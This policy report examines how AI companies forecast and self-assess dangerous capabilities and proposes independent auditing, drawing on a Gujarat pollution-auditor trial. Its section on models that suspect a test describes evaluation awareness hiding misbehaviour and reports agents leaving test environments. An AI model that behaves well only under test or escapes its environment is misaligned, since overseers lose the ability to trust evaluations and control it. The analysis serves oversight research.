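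The earlier judgements had been too hesitant to say that the threshold had been crossed. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

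Nobody can measure a speed-up precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team settled on a factor of about two, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three. The part of the estimate based on test scores came out at 1.9, but ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on what the team assumed about the difficulty of the tests. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which makes later progress look faster by comparison. News reports left out most of these caveats. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

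METR judged that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The role of those other causes gives some support to Anthropic's April judgement that the gains in Mythos Preview came from sources other than AI. Several employees had at first claimed that the model had made important research advances, but Anthropic checked the claims and found that they did not hold up.

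Outsiders had expected less acceleration than this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team was surprised, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People who doubted the staff surveys had good reasons, but they underestimated overall progress.

Anthropic's foresight is also hard to judge because the company changed its threshold as its models were approaching it. In February the threshold was a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and the 16 employees answered questions about that version. Anthropic replaced it later that month, and in April clarified the definition of doubling after readers found it ambiguous.

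### Warnings that came early

The best-known early judgement was OpenAI's in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was right that language models would write convincing text cheaply, but GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm.

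OpenAI's mistake delayed a model with no paying customers by nine months. Critics at the time suspected a publicity stunt. Whatever OpenAI's motives were, the critics had a point about its incentives, because warning that a model is dangerously good also advertises it, whereas DuPont had nothing comparable to gain from announcing that C8 was toxic.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, as a precaution. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for known weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block those related to weapons. Classifiers also block some harmless requests, which annoys customers.

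That decision has held up fairly well. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon, so the safeguards were in place well before the company was confident it needed them. Nobody can tell whether they stopped an attack in the meantime. About a week before the safeguards took effect, Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It called the change minor, but easing the requirement just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

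### Forecasts that came late

Companies have also asked outsiders when dangerous abilities would arrive. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models on hacking, persuasion, copying themselves and reasoning about themselves for a 2024 paper, "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities", and found no strong dangerous capabilities. It then commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would do well on such tests. Their median forecasts ranged from about 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability.

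Those dates look reasonable for hacking. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level that Google DeepMind had set below its hacking threshold, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview a year later. But the later results mostly come from different tests, and a five-year range covering several abilities is hard to get wrong.

Experts on biological weapons did worse. For a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when an AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by the time the study came out.

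The same experts had estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached that level. AI had already reached it while they thought it was at least five years away, so by their own estimates the risk had already risen fivefold. They may have overestimated what the test result would mean, since a written test does not show that a model can guide a beginner through practical work. They knew more about viruses than about AI, and a planner who used their dates would have prepared safeguards too late.

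### Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the trend that Anthropic had expected it to follow. Anthropic's April 2026 system card reported the results of tests on biology and automated research, and of another staff survey. METR and Epoch AI also had brief access to the model before its release. On an unpublished research problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main ideas, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but it judged ideas poorly and was too confident in its conclusions.

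Anthropic was most worried about the model's hacking ability, which it considered a large advance. It therefore gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

That month Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but could not tell whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding them. Anthropic was therefore right about at least one of the two abilities. Seven months is longer than the gap between two rounds of testing, so a company that had based its safety margin on the old trend could have found that margin too small.

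Companies would have paid a lot to use Mythos, unlike GPT-2. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting it, at least for two months, which is better evidence that Anthropic believed the model was dangerous than a warning would be. But Anthropic also gained attention and the goodwill of the organisations it chose to give access, so it gave up less than the lost sales suggest.

### Models that suspect a test

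Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested can pass and still behave badly in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks for harmful intentions.

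A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. But suppose a model misbehaves in one case out of a hundred when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If a company runs 1,000 tests and the model is suspicious in 96 per cent of them, only the other 40 can reveal the misbehaviour. The chance that all 40 are clean is 0.99⁴⁰, about 67 per cent. If the model were never suspicious, the chance of 1,000 clean tests would be less than one in 20,000.

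Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several limitations of its argument that the risk is acceptable, including that models might recognise tests without evaluators noticing and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and reached other systems. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but it gave no number for either term, so the size of the increase is unclear.

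AT&T's Picturephone trial was also unrepresentative, but AT&T could have found that out by asking who was calling whom. AI companies have a less reliable check. They can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, but a model may suspect this without writing it down.

### Old failures and new ones

Anthropic examined unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence when it followed up the five worrying answers, and earlier companies had done the same. AT&T filtered bad news about Picturephone, and DuPont read its workers' liver tests leniently. Anthropic's case was much less serious, and its conclusion was correct.

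Judging by what they have published, AI companies have mostly not repeated Exxon's secrecy about danger. They publicise their warnings, sometimes too early. The executives who sign the risk reports can also delay a product, so forecasts reach decision-makers more directly than they did at Xerox.

Anthropic also makes some forecasts of a kind that older labs avoided. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an automated method for bypassing its own safeguards against weapons requests by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to try, and Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October. The company graded itself, and "moderate" could mean 40 per cent or 70, but the goal had a deadline and a test that the company could have failed.

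AI companies have much less time than Exxon or Kodak had. Anthropic declared its research threshold met ten weeks after it found Mythos 5.1 in line with current trends. A forecast that was wrong by a year hardly mattered to Kodak in 1978, but AI companies could now release several generations of models in that time.

Once an AI company believes a warning about its models, its position is closer to DuPont's with CFCs. Like DuPont, Anthropic does not want to act alone. It recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". However, DuPont had substitutes to sell, while an AI company that stopped development at a threshold would have only its older models.

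## What would make a company's assessment of itself more believable?

Anthropic was probably right that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, but its staff survey gave outsiders little reason to believe it. People can trust a company's assessment more if the result could have gone against the company, and if they would have heard about it when it did. Several remedies aim to meet these conditions, and the best evidence for any of them comes from a trial of pollution auditors in India.

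### Forecasts on the record

The easiest remedy is for a company to write down what it expects before it tests a model, and to publish the forecasts and their scores afterwards. Dated probabilities would prevent people from later misremembering what they predicted or arguing about how confident they were. OpenAI partly did this with GPT-4, when it recorded a forecast early but announced it only with the result. A company could give a sealed copy of its forecasts to a regulator, who would keep them from rivals until the model's release and then publish them whether they were right or wrong, so that nobody would suspect the company of dropping bad ones.

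There is some evidence from medicine that choosing the measure of success in advance makes results more believable. Around 2000, researchers running large clinical trials in the United States began to register their main outcome before they started, which made it harder to pick whichever outcome looked best afterwards. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. The treatment improved the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 and in two of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care had also improved, which left new treatments less to add.

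Weather forecasters, who were badly overconfident in Glenn Brier's 1950 paper, improved too. American forecasters began giving the public a percentage chance of rain in 1965, and by 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that it rained about as often as the forecasts said. The forecasters had better data by then, but they had also spent a decade finding out the next day whether it had rained.

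An AI company judges whether a model has crossed a threshold only a few times a year, which is too few to measure how accurate its judgements are, so it could also forecast results on individual tests. Ten such forecasts would be too few to tell overconfidence from bad luck. Fifty would make this easier, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gives each of 50 claims an 80 per cent chance will see 30 or fewer come true less than one time in a thousand. This assumes that the test results are independent, but one surprisingly strong model could make dozens of forecasts wrong at once, so the company would need a record that covers several models. An outsider should also choose the questions, because the company could improve its score by choosing easy ones.

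### Testers from outside

Outside testers have less to gain from a favourable answer, and they can look for evidence the company left out, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's staff survey.

Outsiders have been less useful as forecasters. The biology experts who misjudged when AI would match virologists on a written test knew less about current models than the companies did. A company could confidentially show an outside panel the unpublished results its own staff had seen, then record both groups' forecasts. Missing information could then explain much less of any difference between the two sets of forecasts.

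Testers also need good access. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that AI companies can sign in the European Union. Under the code, 20 working days is long enough for most tests. Where appropriate, testers should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because they learn little about what a model could do if it refuses dangerous requests. Researchers who study a model after its release must be free to publish, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

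The company chooses who tests its model before release, so a tester who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a way to remove that reason. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required many highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors caught filing false reports could lose their licences. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, and a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

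The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of these auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, giving the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other factories continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges checked readings at factories in both groups.

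| | Factory hires auditor | Assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fall just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of airborne particles that fall just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely report as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Auditors hired by the factories reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors assigned by the researchers were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, though they still reported too many readings just below it (between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit). Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned them, so better auditors can't explain the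 whole improvement.

Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories with assigned auditors than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how much the readings vary.) Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the other group, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

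Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain why the dirtiest factories improved most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so factories only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

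The researchers cannot tell which change mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the gains might shrink over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

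### From factories to AI companies

An AI company's testers have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them, just as auditors do. To reduce it, AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign their testers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in industries where auditors need time to learn about a client, and assignments of that length would suit AI companies.

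Checking the people who test AI models would be harder than checking an auditor's particle reading, which a college could repeat within a couple of weeks using the same method and compare with the legal limit. Two honest teams can disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because the answer depends on how hard they try to get dangerous help from it and what they think an attacker could do with that help. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests, mark the answers again and interview the same employees. This would catch invented or careless results, but the second team might misinterpret the results in the same way as the first.

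Gujarat also had many more audits. If an auditor falsifies *n* readings and the colleges repeat a fifth of all readings at random, the chance that they repeat at least one false reading is

1 − 0.8^*n*

If one in five readings is checked at random, a firm that submits ten false ones has about an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked, so regular cheating is risky. But a firm that assesses two AI models a year and misreports both would escape a check 64 per cent of the time, so an AI regulator would have to recheck every assessment, or at least some of the tests in each one.

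Factories could clean up before an audit because auditors booked their visits in advance. The colleges dealt with this by arriving unannounced. Unannounced tests are less useful against evaluation awareness, since a model may recognise a test from its content.

The biggest difference is who sets and enforces the limit. The law set Gujarat's pollution limits, and the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. AI companies mostly write their own thresholds, and Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated research as its models were approaching it. An honest auditor could report that a model had crossed a threshold, but the report would have much less effect if the company could then move the threshold or ignore it.

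### Letting staff speak

Auditors mostly see what a company shows them. DuPont's staff knew a great deal about the dangers of C8, but that knowledge stayed in the company's files until a lawyer forced DuPont to hand them over. Protected channels let employees report such dangers to senior managers or regulators without losing their jobs.

Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees are an important source of information about their companies. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought about 17 per cent of them to light, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the main financial regulator. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, the employees' share was 41 per cent. Most of the employees whose names became public lost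 their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed, which gave other employees good reason to stay quiet.

A worrying forecast is harder to report than a fraud, because the company may not have broken any law. Employees may also fear losing money. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after the news site Vox reported it.

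California's AI transparency law, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but only if their job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. An engineer with other duties who notices a misleading claim may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers lawbreaking.

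A company can also reduce the pressure on the people who write its assessments. Under the EU code's preferred arrangement, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. Some evidence for this comes from a 2011 study of one credit rating agency by John Griffin and Dragon Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite. The agency's monitoring team judged complex investments more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

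### What the rules require

No current rule combines the random assignment, central payment and repeat checks used in the Gujarat experiment. New York's law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's.

| Rule | Who chooses and pays the assessor | What the public sees | When an estimate proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The company chooses and provides resources | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risk | The company must update its report if the error undermines its safety case |
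| California's law | The company, if it uses one | The safety framework and a report on each new model | No fine for an honest, reasonable mistake; up to $1 million for a misleading statement |
| New York's law | The company, if it uses one | Much the same as in California | Fines for breaking the law, up to $1 million at first and $3 million later, but not for a wrong forecast alone |
| White House Accord | The company | A plan for safety controls; no stated duty to publish the audit | No stated consequence |

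The EU code is the only one of these that requires companies to forecast when a model will become more dangerous. Companies must define measurable risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They must explain their assumptions, but they can give the estimate as a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and can use forecasts made jointly with other companies.

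These estimates go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models. The public may never see them, because companies need to publish only summaries and can remove commercial secrets. The code doesn't require anyone to check how accurate the estimates were, but it says a company's safety margin should take account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". For example, if a company expected to reach a tier in 12 months and reached it in eight, then the next time it estimates 12 months, it could prepare its safeguards within eight.

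Without published scores, a company has a reason to forecast late dates. Under the code, companies should act before going ahead if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so an early date can mean paying for safeguards sooner.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the EU's AI Act applies to companies whether they sign or not. The European Commission says enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Much still depends on how the Commission interprets words such as "appropriate". In July 2026, signatories and the AI Office discussed how to carry out the code's safety commitments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses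 AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

California requires a company to disclose how far it used outside assessors, but does not require it to use any. The company must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, but the public does not see this summary. The state can fine a company for failing to follow its own published framework. The possibility of a fine makes the framework more than a statement of good intentions, but also gives the company a reason to promise less in it.

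Under the White House Accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies must also form internal safety teams and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

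Each company will hire its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the government's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The accord itself gives the task force no way to punish them. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But the vice president had said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

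### The companies' case for assessing themselves

AI companies have good reasons to do much of this work themselves. Their staff can watch a model throughout training, and they know how the company uses it before release. With Mythos, this gave Anthropic's employees an advantage over outside forecasters.

Outside assessment also takes time. Anthropic's judgement about its research threshold changed within ten weeks, and a four-week outside test would have taken up two-fifths of that period. A company's own staff can start testing as soon as a model is ready and report a problem the same day.

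Secrecy matters for safety as well as profit. Testers who study biological weapons may handle information that could help an attacker, and everyone with access to an unreleased model is another person it could be stolen from. Qualified testers are also scarce. The EU code allows a company to go ahead without a qualified tester if it has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

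These are good reasons to let companies run their own tests, but weaker reasons to leave those tests unchecked. Outsiders know less partly because companies decide what to show them. Assessors who follow a company all year would need less time before each release. Financial auditors routinely see confidential information. A company can also publish how likely it thought a result was, and whether it was right, without describing a weapon.

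The shortage of testers is harder to get around. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but random assignment achieves little if only two or three organisations can do the work and all of them depend on the same few companies. Even without outside experts, though, a company can write down a probability before a test and hand over a sealed copy.
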